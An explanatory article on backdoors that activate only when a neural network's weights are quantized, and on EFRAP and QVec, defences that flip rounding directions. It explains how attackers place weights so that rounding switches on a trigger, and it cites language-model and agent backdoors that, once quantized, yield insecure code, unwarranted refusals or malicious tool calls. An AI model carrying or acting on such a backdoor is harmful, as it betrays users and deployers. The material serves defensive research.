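# Changing how weights are rounded to stop backdoors in quantized neural networks

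## How can a backdoor stay hidden until a model is quantized?

A neural network computes its output from an input and a large set of stored numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, usually as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Quantization then rounds them to a coarser set of values, such as 8-bit or 4-bit integers. People quantize models to fit them onto phones, microcontrollers and modest graphics cards, because a quantized model takes up less space and needs less computing power, while its outputs stay nearly the same.

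A quantization-conditioned backdoor exploits the small changes that rounding makes to a model's weights. An attacker trains the model to behave properly at full precision, as released, and to misbehave once a user has rounded its weights. Since the rounding switches the backdoor on, one family of defences rounds selected weights to the grid value that the standard rule would not pick. The main example is EFRAP (error-guided flipped rounding with activation preservation), which Li, Cai and colleagues proposed in *Nearest is Not Dearest* (2024).

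### Rounding weights to a grid

The distance between neighbouring grid values is the step size, s, which some papers call the scale. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (Tian, Suya and colleagues, 2021) describes one simple way to set it, which is to divide the range between the smallest and largest weights by the number of levels. Eight bits give 256 levels and four bits give 16, so over the same range a 4-bit grid has steps sixteen times as wide.

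Li and colleagues write the quantizer like this:

Q(W) = s · clip(⌊W/s⌋ + R, n, p)

Quantization divides each weight W by the step size s, rounds the result down to a whole number, and adds R, which is 1 for rounding up and 0 for rounding down. It then clips the result, replacing anything below n with n and anything above p with p (−8 and 7 on a signed 4-bit grid), and multiplies by s to return to the original scale. The standard rule, nearest rounding, picks whichever R gives a result closer to W. Writing R as a separate variable lets a defender choose either value for each weight instead.

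Here are three weights on a grid with s = 0.1, with no clipping:

| Weight W | W/s | Rounded down | R under nearest rounding | Stored value | Truncation error e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 2.3 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.37 | 3.7 | 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| −0.146 | −1.46 | −2 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.046 |

The last column shows the truncation error, the absolute difference between a weight and its nearest-rounded value. It is at most half a step unless the weight is clipped. Flipping a weight means using the other R, which changes the error from e to s − e. Flipping 0.23 to 0.3 more than doubles its error, from 0.03 to 0.07, while flipping −0.146 to −0.2 increases its error only from 0.046 to 0.054.

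Rounding also discards information. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of 10.8 and 11.2, which both become 11 on a grid of whole numbers. In the table's grid, every weight between 0.15 and 0.25 becomes 0.2. In a network with millions of weights, a vast number of different full-precision models therefore round to the same quantized model, and they may behave differently from it and from each other. A conditioned backdoor depends on this, because the attacker releases a full-precision model that behaves well but becomes malicious when rounded.

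### From ordinary backdoors to conditioned ones

An ordinary backdoor needs only a trigger, an input pattern that the attacker chooses in advance. In image classification, the trigger is often a small white square in the corner of the picture; in face recognition, it might be a particular pair of glasses. The backdoored model classifies normal pictures correctly but puts any picture with the trigger into the attacker's target class.

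A backdoored model's clean accuracy is the share of test inputs without a trigger that it classifies correctly. Its attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that it assigns to the target class. An attacker wants clean accuracy close to that of a model without a backdoor and an ASR close to 100%.

Quantization usually leaves an ordinary backdoor in place. In *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues trained 40 networks with ordinary backdoors and found that quantizing them changed the attack success rate by about 10 percentage points on average. To test whether large differences between full-precision and quantized versions might arise by chance, they also added random noise to the weights of 40 clean networks, and the accuracy losses after quantization stayed small. So a large difference in behaviour between a model and its quantized version has to be trained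 in deliberately.

*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) formalizes four requirements that attackers train a model to meet. At full precision, the model must classify both clean and triggered inputs correctly, ignoring the trigger. After quantization, it must still classify clean inputs correctly but assign triggered inputs to the target class. Only the last requirement is malicious. An honest developer would want the other three, so a user who compares accuracy before and after quantization sees nothing odd.

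Rounding moves each weight by less than half a step, but these small moves can activate a backdoor because they happen in every layer at once, and the attacker has had all of training to choose which side of a grid value each weight sits on. Li and colleagues describe the result as a set of weights whose nearest-rounding errors together push the model into its backdoored version. Yang and colleagues moved the weights gradually from their full-precision values towards the rounded ones, and the model's behaviour shifted gradually from benign to malicious.

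A backdoor that almost never works at full precision can work almost every time after quantization. Ma and colleagues attacked ResNet-18, a widely used image network, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. At full precision, the backdoored model had a clean accuracy of 93.93%, compared with 93.44% for their clean ResNet-18. Its ASR was 0.63%, which they attribute to the mistakes any imperfect classifier makes. After an ordinary 8-bit conversion with TensorFlow Lite, Google's toolkit for small devices, clean accuracy was 93.47% and the ASR was 99.71%.

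The backdoor is not always fully inactive before quantization. Hong and colleagues reported an ASR of 9% to 29% at full precision on CIFAR-10, rising to between 96% and 100% at 4 bits. Some of the full-precision ASR may come from counting images that truly belong to the target class, since a perfect ten-class model would then score 10%. Tian and colleagues exclude these images. Counting cannot explain all of it, because one of Hong and colleagues' full-precision models had an ASR of 22% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. In their VGG16 network on CIFAR-10, 8-bit quantization hardly changed the ASR, which was 31% at 8 bits but 96% at 4 bits.

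*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) replicates the effect on CIFAR-10, comparing a model whose backdoor stays hidden until quantization with a control model that carries an ordinary backdoor. At 32 bits, both models had a clean accuracy of about 83%, but only the control was vulnerable, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 94.9%. At 8 bits, both had an ASR above 90%.

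### What each side controls

This line of research uses a supply-chain threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker and the defender can each know and do. The attacker provides the model, either by training it for a customer or posting it on a public model hub, and controls the training data and objective. Quantization tools are public, so the attacker can also study the ones users are likely to run.

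The attacker has no influence over the model after releasing it. Yang and colleagues state that the attacker cannot alter the user's quantization software, does not control its exact settings, and cannot adapt the model later. They exclude a separate class of attacks that tamper with the quantization tool itself. Any defence that works through rounding must also exclude these attacks, because the defender has to control the rounding to change it.

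The defender holds the full-precision weights, does the quantizing, and has a little clean data. Li and colleagues allow their defence 1% of the clean data, without labels, which would be 500 of the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10's training set. This is roughly what quantization tools need anyway. Many of them also round the network's intermediate values, called activations. The range of these values depends on the input, so the tool runs a small calibration set of ordinary inputs through the model to choose a suitable grid.

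The defender does not know the trigger, the target class, or whether the model has a backdoor at all. A usable defence therefore has to use little compute and do little harm to models without a backdoor, since it will be run on them too.

Tian and colleagues tested whether an unusual calibration set, which the attacker could not predict, would disrupt their attack. They calibrated object and traffic-sign classifiers on photographs of house numbers. Average ASR fell in most cases but stayed above 56% for every network. The attack relies only on how weights are rounded, which the choice of calibration images does not affect. The attacker does have to predict the rounding rule, and the attacks assume the default, which is rounding to the nearest value.

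### Why checking the released model does not help

Testing a downloaded full-precision model can miss this kind of backdoor, because most detectors look for signs of a working trigger, and the trigger does not work until the model is quantized. For each class, Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector, computes the smallest patch that would make the model classify pictures of every other class as that class. A class with a suspiciously small patch is probably a backdoor target, and the detector flags a model if its anomaly index is above 2. When Ma and colleagues ran it on their ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the index was 1.16 at full precision and 3.11 after quantization. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, eight full-precision models stayed under the threshold, and Neural Cleanse flagged the wrong classes in the ninth.

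Inspecting the full-precision model can sometimes reveal the backdoor. Tian and colleagues also tried Meta Neural Trojan Detection, which trains a separate classifier on thousands of clean and backdoored networks to tell them apart. They scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it scored 0.96 on ordinary backdoors and 0.77 on conditioned ones at full precision, so the attack left some statistical trace in the weights. It scored 0.99 on the quantized versions.

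The obvious remedy is to test the quantized model. Tian and colleagues recommend this, and compare the problem to an old class of security bug in which a program checks one thing and then uses another. The advice is sound, but people mostly don't follow it. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) notes that the overwhelming majority of tests of backdoor defences assume a full-precision model, which is rarely what gets deployed. Ma and colleagues give practical reasons. Detectors are designed for 32-bit models, and the files that TensorFlow Lite produces contain integers and scaling factors without the structure a detector needs. Each quantization setting also produces a different model, which has to be inspected separately.

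The detectors are also less reliable on quantized models than the figure of 0.99 implies. Neural Cleanse raised an alarm on only four of the nine that Ma and colleagues tested, and Meta Neural Trojan Detection failed altogether in their tests. They blame the coarse 8-bit outputs that TensorFlow Lite produces, whereas Tian and colleagues used PyTorch, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to. In any case, a user who discards a model after an alarm still needs a working one.

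Repairing the quantized model is harder still. Most repair methods calculate how the model's error would change if each weight moved slightly, then use these gradients to adjust the weights. Rounding interferes with this calculation. In the example above, moving a weight from 0.23 to 0.24 leaves the stored value at 0.2, so the output does not change and the gradient is zero. Past 0.25 the stored value jumps to 0.3, and at the jump the gradient is undefined. Developers who train with quantization in mind work around this with the straight-through estimator, which treats the rounding step as if it had an ordinary slope. Even then, a small correction to a weight stored as 0.2 still rounds back to 0.2.

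The remaining option is to repair the model at full precision and then quantize it, but the backdoor is inactive during the repair. Results have been inconsistent. In tests by Li and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at 8 bits, fine-tuning (further training) on a labeled 5% of the data cut the attack success rate of one conditioned backdoor from 99% to 3% but left another at 99%. Hong and colleagues found that fine-tuning the whole network removed their own backdoor, but they doubted that this helps the people at risk, because anyone with the data and hardware to retrain a large model has less reason to download one from a stranger.

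### The attacks behind the experiments

Tests of rounding defences repeatedly use three attacks on image classifiers that date from 2021 to 2023. In all three, the trigger is a small patch in the picture.

CompArtifact, the attack by Tian and colleagues, assumes that the user quantizes with PyTorch's standard tool. It transfers poorly between bit-widths, so the tests use separate models for 8-bit and 4-bit quantization.

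Qu-ANTI-zation, by Hong and colleagues, describes an attack that works at several bit-widths with a single model. The attack also survived some quantization methods that handle extreme values separately to limit accuracy loss.

Ma and colleagues aimed their PQBackdoor attack at commercial toolkits and showed that it works on TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile. They reported it to the TensorFlow Lite team, who confirmed that adjusting the toolkit could not fix the problem, because it is caused by post-training quantization in general.

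Li and colleagues reproduced all three attacks on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate (ASR), both in per cent and measured without any defence. The full-precision figures come from the supplement to *Nearest Is Not Dearest*, which reports 93.44 / 0.44 for a clean network.

| Attack | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompArtifact, 8-bit model | 91.46 / 1.26 | 88.59 / 99.87 | – |
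| CompArtifact, 4-bit model | 93.68 / 1.33 | – | 90.27 / 99.49 |
| Qu-ANTI-zation | 93.17 / 2.18 | 91.72 / 99.16 | 88.60 / 100.0 |
| PQBackdoor | 86.43 / 2.67 | 85.16 / 99.11 | 81.31 / 96.74 |

In the PQBackdoor row, the full-precision model is seven points less accurate than a clean network, which might put a careful user off before the backdoor becomes active. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the higher accuracy originally reported for the attack until they trained for longer, which raised it to about 93%.

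Many attacks on language models need no trigger. Yang and colleagues point out that quantization alone can bring out the harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code or refusing reasonable requests. For these attacks, ASR is the share of test prompts on which that behaviour appears. Agents, which are language models that operate software tools, are also vulnerable to attacks activated by quantization. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) built agents that made no malicious tool calls on held-out triggered inputs at full precision, but made them on 76% to 100% of such inputs under the most effective quantization format for each model and task.

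## Why look at the size of the rounding errors?

A defender who rounds some weights the other way needs a rule for choosing them, because every flip moves a weight further from its full-precision value and too many flips can ruin the model. EFRAP favours the weights with the largest rounding errors, on the theory that these carry most of the backdoor. Flipping these weights also adds the least error in any model, backdoored or not, and this simpler explanation fits much of the evidence for the theory too.

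### The argument for large errors

Li and colleagues point out that the rounding errors together activate the backdoor. They reason that a weight with a large error can contribute more to this effect than a weight with a small error. A defender should therefore flip the rounding of the weights with the largest errors first.

A weight that sits on a grid value does not move during quantization, so it cannot help switch the backdoor on. A weight midway between two grid values moves by half a step, the most that nearest rounding allows. Weights near a midpoint are also useful to an attacker because a tiny change decides whether they round up or down. Training can therefore shift such a weight's quantized value by a whole step and leave the full-precision model almost unchanged.

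A large rounding error gives a backdoor room to operate, but the backdoor may not depend on it. The weight may have almost no influence on the output, or its error may happen to work against the backdoor. Li and colleagues present the claim as an intuition and look to an experiment for support.

They write about "neurons" with large "error norms", meaning single weights with a large truncation error e. Their formula has a separate entry for each weight, and their method makes a separate decision for each one. The wording can mislead because a neuron is usually a unit that adds up many weighted inputs, and a norm usually measures a whole list of numbers.

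### The flipping experiment

Li and colleagues trained three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with the PQBackdoor attack. For each network, they worked out whether nearest rounding would round each weight up or down, then quantized the model with that direction flipped for a chosen share of the weights. In one version they flipped the weights with the largest rounding errors, and in the other those with the smallest. They ran both versions at 8 and 4 bits with different shares.

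Flipping the 10% of weights with the largest errors reduced the ASR to nearly 0% at both bit-widths, while flipping small-error weights reduced it less. At 8 bits the networks kept most of their clean accuracy. At 4 bits the results varied widely between the three networks and accuracy could fall severely, so Li and colleagues judged the simple rule unusable at that bit-width.

They suggest that some weights serve both the backdoor and ordinary classification, for example in the early layers, which detect basic visual features. The wider steps of the 4-bit grid must also contribute, because each flip moves a weight further.

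To check for shared weights, they removed the "neurons" with the top 10% of errors one at a time and measured how clean accuracy and ASR changed. Most removals affected ASR, and some also hurt clean accuracy. This fits their explanation but is weak evidence for the claim about error size, because they did not remove small-error neurons for comparison. It is also unclear whether "neuron" means a single weight here, since removing one weight out of millions would rarely have a visible effect.

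The flipping experiment compares large errors with small ones, which makes it the best direct evidence for the theory. But it covers only one attack on one type of network, and it doesn't include a group of randomly chosen weights for comparison.

### Large errors are cheap to flip

Since a flip changes a weight's error from e to s − e, its squared error grows by

(s − e)² − e² = s² − 2se

The larger the original error, the smaller this increase:

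| Error before the flip | Error after the flip | Increase in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05s | 0.95s | 0.9s² |
| 0.25s | 0.75s | 0.5s² |
| 0.45s | 0.55s | 0.1s² |

A weight just short of the midpoint between two grid values is almost as close to one as to the other, so the choice between them has little effect on the model. A weight close to one grid value moves nearly a full step if it is rounded to the other.

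The choice of which weights to flip makes a large difference over a whole network. Suppose the errors are spread evenly from 0 to s/2, as we would roughly expect when the grid is fine. Nearest rounding then leaves an average squared error of s²/12 per weight. Flipping the 10% of weights with the largest errors raises this average by 6%, while flipping the 10% with the smallest errors more than doubles it.

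Squared error is only a rough guide to lost accuracy, because some weights matter more than others. But a defender who flips large-error weights should still expect to keep more clean accuracy than one who flips the same number of small-error weights, wherever the backdoor is. The better accuracy in the flipping experiment therefore isn't evidence that large errors carry the backdoor.

### Does flipping a large error do more to the backdoor?

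Cheapness does not explain why ASR fell further when Li and colleagues flipped large-error weights. A simple approximation shows what would. Suppose that small changes to the weights simply add up, and let g be the strength with which moving a given weight pushes the output towards the attacker's target. If nearest rounding moves the weight in the attacker's favour, it contributes g × e to the backdoor. After a flip, the weight sits on the other side of its full-precision value and contributes −g × (s − e). The flip has reduced the total push towards the backdoor by

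g × e + g × (s − e) = g × s

The error e has dropped out, so flipping a small-error weight damages the backdoor as much as flipping a large-error weight with the same g, provided that both errors originally favoured the attacker. Having more room therefore doesn't by itself make large-error weights better targets.

The theory also assumes that large errors point towards the backdoor more consistently than small ones do. This is plausible because an attacker gains little from controlling the direction of a tiny error, so those directions may be mostly random after training. Flipping the rounding of a small-error weight would then be about as likely to strengthen the backdoor as to weaken it, whereas flipping large-error weights would mostly weaken it. The ASR results for PQBackdoor fit this account.

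These experiments do not settle the matter, because flipping the rounding of weights with small errors also disturbs the network far more than flipping those with large errors. The approximation becomes unreliable for large disturbances, especially at 4 bits. A cleaner experiment would compare groups of flips that add the same total squared error. If the errors are evenly spread, flipping the 10% of weights with the largest errors adds about as much squared error as flipping the 0.5% with the smallest.

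That ratio also gives a defender good reason to start with large errors even if the theory is wrong. The theory matters more for predicting which attacks the rule will stop. If the only advantage of targeting large-error weights is that flipping them adds little rounding error, an attack that relies on other weights could survive.

### EFRAP without the error weighting

The full EFRAP method does not flip a fixed share of the weights. It runs an optimization that gives each weight an incentive to flip, multiplied by its truncation error, and balances this against the need to keep the network's behaviour on ordinary inputs. In an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes, Li and colleagues dropped the multiplier so that every weight had the same incentive. They tested this at 8 bits on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 and PQBackdoor:

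| Version | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest rounding | 85.16 | 99.11 |
| EFRAP without error weighting | 86.06 | 2.99 |
| EFRAP | 86.52 | 2.38 |

Error weighting raised clean accuracy by 0.46 percentage points and lowered the attack success rate by 0.61. These are averages over at least three runs, and Li and colleagues say the standard deviation in their experiments is usually below 2 points, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. In this test, the method kept nearly all of its protection without error weighting, the part based on the theory.

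The theory could still be right, because the ablation only partly removes the influence of error size. EFRAP also tries to keep each layer's output close to that of the full-precision model, which favours flips that add little error to the output. The optimization would therefore tend to flip weights with large rounding errors even if it isn't explicitly designed to. Comparing the weights flipped by each version would show how much the two sets overlap.

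Error weighting might also matter more at 4 bits, where a poorly chosen flip does more harm, but the 4-bit ablation did not include a version without it. Li and colleagues add that methods that only preserve a layer's output, without encouraging flips, sometimes weakened the backdoor too, though they did not test this comprehensively. If this holds up, some of EFRAP's success comes from departing from nearest rounding in any sensible way.

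### What happens as the errors grow

Yang and colleagues treat all the rounding errors as a single change to the model, δ = Q(W) − W. Each entry of δ is one weight's truncation error, signed to show its direction. The gradual shift in behaviour described earlier occurs along W + αδ, as α rises from 0 (full precision) to 1 (quantized). They report this shift but give no measurements along the path.

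A gradual change supports the idea that the rounding errors activate the backdoor together, and it makes the additive approximation above more plausible. But it cannot show that large errors matter most, because increasing α enlarges every error by the same factor.

They measured loss in more detail, computing how far a language model's output was from the attacker's intended output on each prompt, before and after quantization. In attacked models, quantization consistently brought the output closer to the attacker's goal. In clean models, the changes were small and had no consistent direction, with a slight tendency to move away from that goal. So the errors in an attacked model do point towards the backdoor as a group, and Li and colleagues' argument starts from this finding.

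Yang and colleagues also built a defence, QVec, which moves the weights in the opposite direction, to W − αδ, before rounding them. This turns out to be closely related to flipping large errors. On an evenly spaced grid that stays fixed, the correction increases a weight's distance from its nearest grid value from e to (1 + α)e. The weight rounds to the other side once this distance exceeds s/2, so the correction flips exactly those weights with

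e > s / (2(1 + α))

As α rises, the method flips weights with progressively smaller rounding errors, starting from the largest. At α = 0.3, for example, it flips every weight with an error above about 0.38s, which is 23% of the weights if the errors are evenly spread.

Their tests of different values of α are therefore relevant to the theory about error size. In Gemma-2B, a small language model with 18 blocks of layers, they corrected six blocks at a time. ASR dropped sharply at around α = 0.4 when they corrected only the first six or only the middle six, and fell more gradually when they corrected only the last six. Flipping the largest errors in a third of the blocks can be enough to disable the backdoor, which evidently does not depend on a few weights in one place.

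Yang and colleagues also tested whether it matters which weight has which error. They shuffled the entries of δ within each layer, which kept the overall sizes the same but no longer matched each error to its weight. The original correction worked best at α between 0.2 and 0.4, while the shuffled one needed about 0.8 and was less effective. They conclude that the direction of the correction is critical.

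The number of flips complicates this comparison, because the shuffled correction flips far fewer weights than the original at the same α. It pushes about half of the weights towards the grid value they would have rounded to anyway. If the errors are evenly spread and the grid is fixed, the original correction flips a share α/(1 + α) of the weights and the shuffled one flips α/4. The original therefore flips 17% to 29% of the weights at its best settings, and the shuffled version flips 20% at α = 0.8. Much of the difference in α may reflect how many weights each correction flips. Comparing ASR at equal numbers of flips would test more fairly whether the direction of the correction matters.

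### How large must a change be to activate a backdoor?

If a backdoor needs a certain amount of weight change to switch on, a defender might hope to stay below that amount. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* proves a lower limit of this kind. For a given input, let γ be the margin, the gap between the model's score for the correct class and its highest score for any other class. Let L be a limit on how fast the scores can change as the weights change. Any change Δθ to the weights that alters the predicted class must then satisfy

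‖Δθ‖ ≥ γ / (√2 L)

Here ‖Δθ‖ is the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. A confident prediction has a large margin, so overturning it takes a larger change.

The paper uses a ResNet-18 to check the limit, with a backdoor that activates when pruning sets a share of the weights to zero. For one input, the margin was 2.55 and L was about 564, so no change to the weights smaller than about 0.0032 could alter the prediction. Pruning 10% of the weights produced a change of 0.0020, and the prediction stayed the same, as the theorem guarantees. The prediction first changed at 17% pruning, when the total change to the weights was 0.0914, almost 29 times the limit.

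With a gap that wide, the limit is little help against quantization. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and evenly spread rounding errors on that many weights add up to a total change of roughly 960 times the step size. To keep this change below 0.0032, the step size would have to be about 0.000003. An 8-bit grid with steps that small would cover a range of less than 0.001, far too narrow for the weights of a real network. These figures come from one input and one model, but they are so far from practical values that a somewhat different margin would not make the guarantee useful.

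The limit also treats all changes of the same size alike. Nearest rounding produces the smallest total change of any rounding, and every flip increases it. By this measure a flipped model is more at risk than a nearest-rounded one, yet in the experiments above the nearest-rounded model had the active backdoor. The theorem can be used to show that a very small change is harmless, but not to find which weights carry a backdoor once the change is large enough.

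Another theorem in the paper comes closer to answering that question. It gives the exact smallest change to a single layer that would produce a chosen output, assuming that the effect of the later layers can be reversed near the current values. For one input, each weight's share of this change is proportional to the strength of the signal it receives from the previous layer and doesn't depend on its distance from a grid value. A moderate rounding error on a weight that receives a strong signal can therefore change the output more than a large error on a weight that receives almost none.

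This suggests that a defence should consider how the errors change a layer's output as well as how large they are. In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) found that repairs based on changes in a layer's output removed backdoors from language models more effectively than repairs based on the weight errors alone.

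## How does error-guided rounding decide which weights to flip?

EFRAP searches for a combination of roundings that moves away from nearest rounding but leaves each layer's output on ordinary inputs almost unchanged. It considers the weights in a layer together because the effect of flipping one depends on how the others round. For example, two flips that would each distort the layer's output on their own can cancel each other out.

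### Two weights that have to flip together

This example was made up for this text. A layer has a step size of 1 and two weights, 0.45 and 1.55. Its single output is the sum of its two inputs, each multiplied by its corresponding weight. An ordinary input is (1, 1), and the trigger changes it to (1, −1). Suppose the rest of the network picks the attacker's class whenever the output is below −1.5.

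| Rounding | Stored weights | Output on clean input (1, 1) | Output on triggered input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full precision) | 0.45, 1.55 | 2 | −1.10 |
| Nearest | 0, 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Both flipped | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Only the first flipped | 1, 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Only the second flipped | 0, 1 | 1 | −1 |

Nearest rounding activates the backdoor, since −2 is below −1.5, and the clean output does not reveal it. Flipping either weight alone stops the backdoor but shifts the clean output by 1. Flipping both stops the backdoor and leaves the clean output at exactly 2, because one weight goes up by as much as the other goes down.

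Real networks also have many good combinations besides nearest rounding. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2020), in *Up or Down?*, rounded the first layer of an ordinary ResNet-18 to 4 bits in 100 random ways and measured accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Nearest rounding gave 52.29%, but 48 of the random roundings did better, and the best reached 63.06%. Rounding every weight up, or every weight down, cut accuracy to 0.10%, no better than guessing. A defender therefore has many alternatives to nearest rounding that don't harm accuracy, but needs a way to find them.

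### Turning a yes-or-no choice into a number

A layer with N weights has 2^N possible roundings, far too many to try. Finding the best one is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a practical time. EFRAP instead searches for a good combination using a technique from AdaRound (adaptive rounding), which Nagel and colleagues developed to make ordinary quantized networks more accurate.

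The technique replaces each choice between down (0) and up (1) with a soft variable C, which can take any value from 0 to 1. During the search, the layer uses the weights

Q(W) = s · clip(⌊W/s⌋ + C, n, p)

This is the quantizer from before with C in place of R. Since C can change smoothly, gradient descent can adjust it in small steps that reduce a loss.

Li and colleagues start each C at the fractional part of W/s. On a grid with s = 0.1, the weight 0.23 has W/s = 2.3, so its C starts at 0.3. The soft weight is then 0.1 × (2 + 0.3) = 0.23, the original value. Unless clipping changes some weights, the search starts with the layer's full-precision weights and moves towards a point where every C is 0 or 1.

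### The three losses

The first loss, the flip term, rewards departures from nearest rounding:

L_F = Σ e · D(C, 1 − R)

Here R is the nearest-rounding choice, 1 − R is the flipped choice, and e is the truncation error. D is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from a yes-or-no answer. It equals −ln C if the flipped choice is to round up and −ln(1 − C) if it is to round down. Either way, D is zero when C reaches the flipped choice and grows without limit as C approaches the nearest-rounding choice. Multiplying by e makes large errors count more, because Li and colleagues believe these carry most of the backdoor.

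The flip term alone would flip every weight, so the second loss, the activation term, protects ordinary behaviour:

L_A = (Wx − Q(W)x)²

For a calibration input x, this is the squared difference between the layer's output with the original weights and its output with the soft ones. It needs no labels, because the full-precision layer's output is the target.

The third loss is a penalty on undecided values:

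L_P = Σ [−4(C − 1/2)² + 1]

This term equals 1 when C is 1/2 and 0 when C is 0 or 1. Without it, C could settle at a value such as 0.48, which suits the activation term but corresponds to no weight on the grid. Rounding C to 0 at the end would then change the layer's output abruptly.

EFRAP minimizes L_F + λ_A L_A + λ_P L_P, where λ_A and λ_P set the relative strength of the last two terms. After every step, it clips each C to between 0 and 1. When the search ends, it rounds a weight up if its C is above 1/2 and down otherwise.

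In the two-weight example, the soft variables C₁ and C₂ start at 0.45 and 0.55, and flipping both weights sets them to 1 and 0. The layer's output on the clean input is 1 + C₁ + C₂, so the activation term is (C₁ + C₂ − 1)². This term rules out single flips, where it equals 1, but it is the same for nearest rounding and the double flip, where it equals 0. The flip term moves the variables toward the double flip by raising C₁ and lowering C₂ at the same rate, which keeps the clean output at 2 throughout.

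This process does not restore the triggered output to its full-precision value of −1.10. Nearest rounding puts it 0.90 too low, and the double flip puts it 1.10 too high. The flip works because it moves the output away from the side the attacker wants. EFRAP never measures the size of that move because the calibration inputs contain no triggers.

Using only one clean input also makes the search unrealistically easy. On a second clean input, (1, 0.5), the full-precision output is 1.225. Nearest rounding gives 1, a squared error of about 0.05, and the double flip gives 1.5, a squared error of about 0.08, so the activation term slightly favours nearest rounding. A real calibration set has hundreds of varied pictures, and few combinations of flips leave the output unchanged on all of them.

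### How strongly each loss pulls on a weight

The slope of each loss with respect to C determines its pull on a weight. The next table shows the pulls on the three weights used earlier, at the start of the search, with s = 0.1 and λ_P = 1. The table omits the activation term because the soft layer still matches the original at this point, so the term and its slope are both zero.

| Weight | C at the start | Flipped choice | e | Pull of the flip term | Pull of the penalty |
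|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.1 up | 1.6 down |
| 0.37 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.1 down | 1.6 up |
| −0.146 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.046 | 0.1 down | 0.32 up |

The flip term initially pulls equally on all three weights, although their errors differ. When the flipped choice is up, the slope of −e ln C has size e/C, which equals s at the start because C starts at e/s. The same holds for weights whose flipped choice is down. Without the multiplier e, the pull would start at s/e and would be strongest on the weights with the smallest errors. Error weighting cancels this bias at the start and favours large errors only later. By the time C reaches the midpoint, the pull is 2e, so it has weakened greatly for a weight with a small error and hardly at all for one that started near the midpoint.

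The penalty works against the flip term, because every C starts on its nearest-rounding side of 1/2 and the penalty pushes it further to that side. With these formulas, the flip term is initially stronger than the penalty only if C lies within s/8 of 1/2. At a step size of s = 0.1, that is 2.5% of the weights if the errors are evenly spread. An 8-bit grid usually has much smaller steps, so the share is usually lower. All the other weights first move towards nearest rounding. This begins to change the layer's output, and the activation term can then push some of them across the midpoint.

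AdaRound, by Nagel and colleagues, reduces this early pull by using the penalty 1 − |2C − 1|^β, which equals EFRAP's when β = 2. It starts with a high β, which makes the penalty almost flat except near 0 and 1, so the variables can move freely. It then lowers β to force them to 0 or 1. EFRAP uses the same penalty curve throughout.

Li and colleagues report that EFRAP usually flips between 1% and 40% of the weights in a layer. The initial pull of the flip term does not easily explain this. The activation term may cause most of the flips, or the implementation may scale the losses differently from the published formulas. If it measured e in grid steps, for example, the flip term would start out stronger than the penalty for about a quarter of the weights. The first explanation fits better with the finding that the outcome hardly changed when Li and colleagues varied λ_A and λ_P between 0.5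 and 4. An eightfold change in the penalty should matter if the relative strength of the penalty and the flip term decided most roundings.

### Where the activation term comes from

The defense aims to keep the model's final predictions accurate by preserving the output of every layer. Li and colleagues justify this with a derivation from AdaRound, which starts from the model's loss on its task and simplifies it to an expression that depends only on the layer's output.

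Let ℓ(W) be the average loss on clean data and ΔW the change that rounding makes to the weights. For a small change, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

ℓ(W + ΔW) − ℓ(W) ≈ g · ΔW + ½ ΔWᵀ H ΔW

The gradient g contains the slope of the loss for each weight. The Hessian H contains the curvature of the loss, including how the effect of changing one weight depends on a change in another. Training stops when no small change improves the loss, so g should be close to zero, and the derivation drops the gradient term.

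The second term is still unusable, because the Hessian of a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights has about 120 trillion entries. Nagel and colleagues therefore ignore interactions between weights in different layers, which leaves a separate problem for each layer. Within a layer with inputs x and outputs z = Wx, take one weight that connects input j to output i and another that connects input o to output m. Their entry in the Hessian is

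(∂²ℓ / ∂zᵢ∂zₘ) · xⱼ · xₒ

The inputs are easy to record, but the curvature with respect to the outputs depends on every later layer. Nagel and colleagues make two more simplifications to remove it. They assume that different outputs do not interact, so the expression is zero unless i = m, and that the curvature for output i is a constant cᵢ, the same for every input picture. The loss then becomes a sum over outputs, in which output i contributes

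cᵢ · E[(ΔWᵢ x)²]

apart from the factor of ½. ΔWᵢ holds the changes to the weights that feed output i, and E is the average over calibration inputs. This is the average squared change in the layer's output, which is what the activation term measures. In the two-weight example it equals (ΔW₁ + ΔW₂)², and it is zero for nearest rounding because the changes of −0.45 and +0.45 cancel.

Nagel and colleagues checked the simplifications on an ordinary ResNet-18 with 4-bit weights. Its ImageNet accuracy at full precision was 69.68%.

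| How the roundings were chosen | Accuracy, first layer quantized (%) | Accuracy, all layers quantized (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest rounding | 52.29 | 23.99 |
| Using the Hessian of the task loss | 68.62 | too costly to compute |
| Using the change in layer output | 69.39 | 65.83 |
| The same, with soft variables | 69.58 | 66.56 |

The crude measure did at least as well as the Hessian in the first layer, and it was the only one practical to compute for the whole network. Soft variables also cut the running time from hours to minutes.

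### Do the assumptions hold for an attacker's model?

An attacked model differs from the one in this test because its training made its behaviour depend on rounding. Some of the derivation's five assumptions are less likely to hold for such a model.

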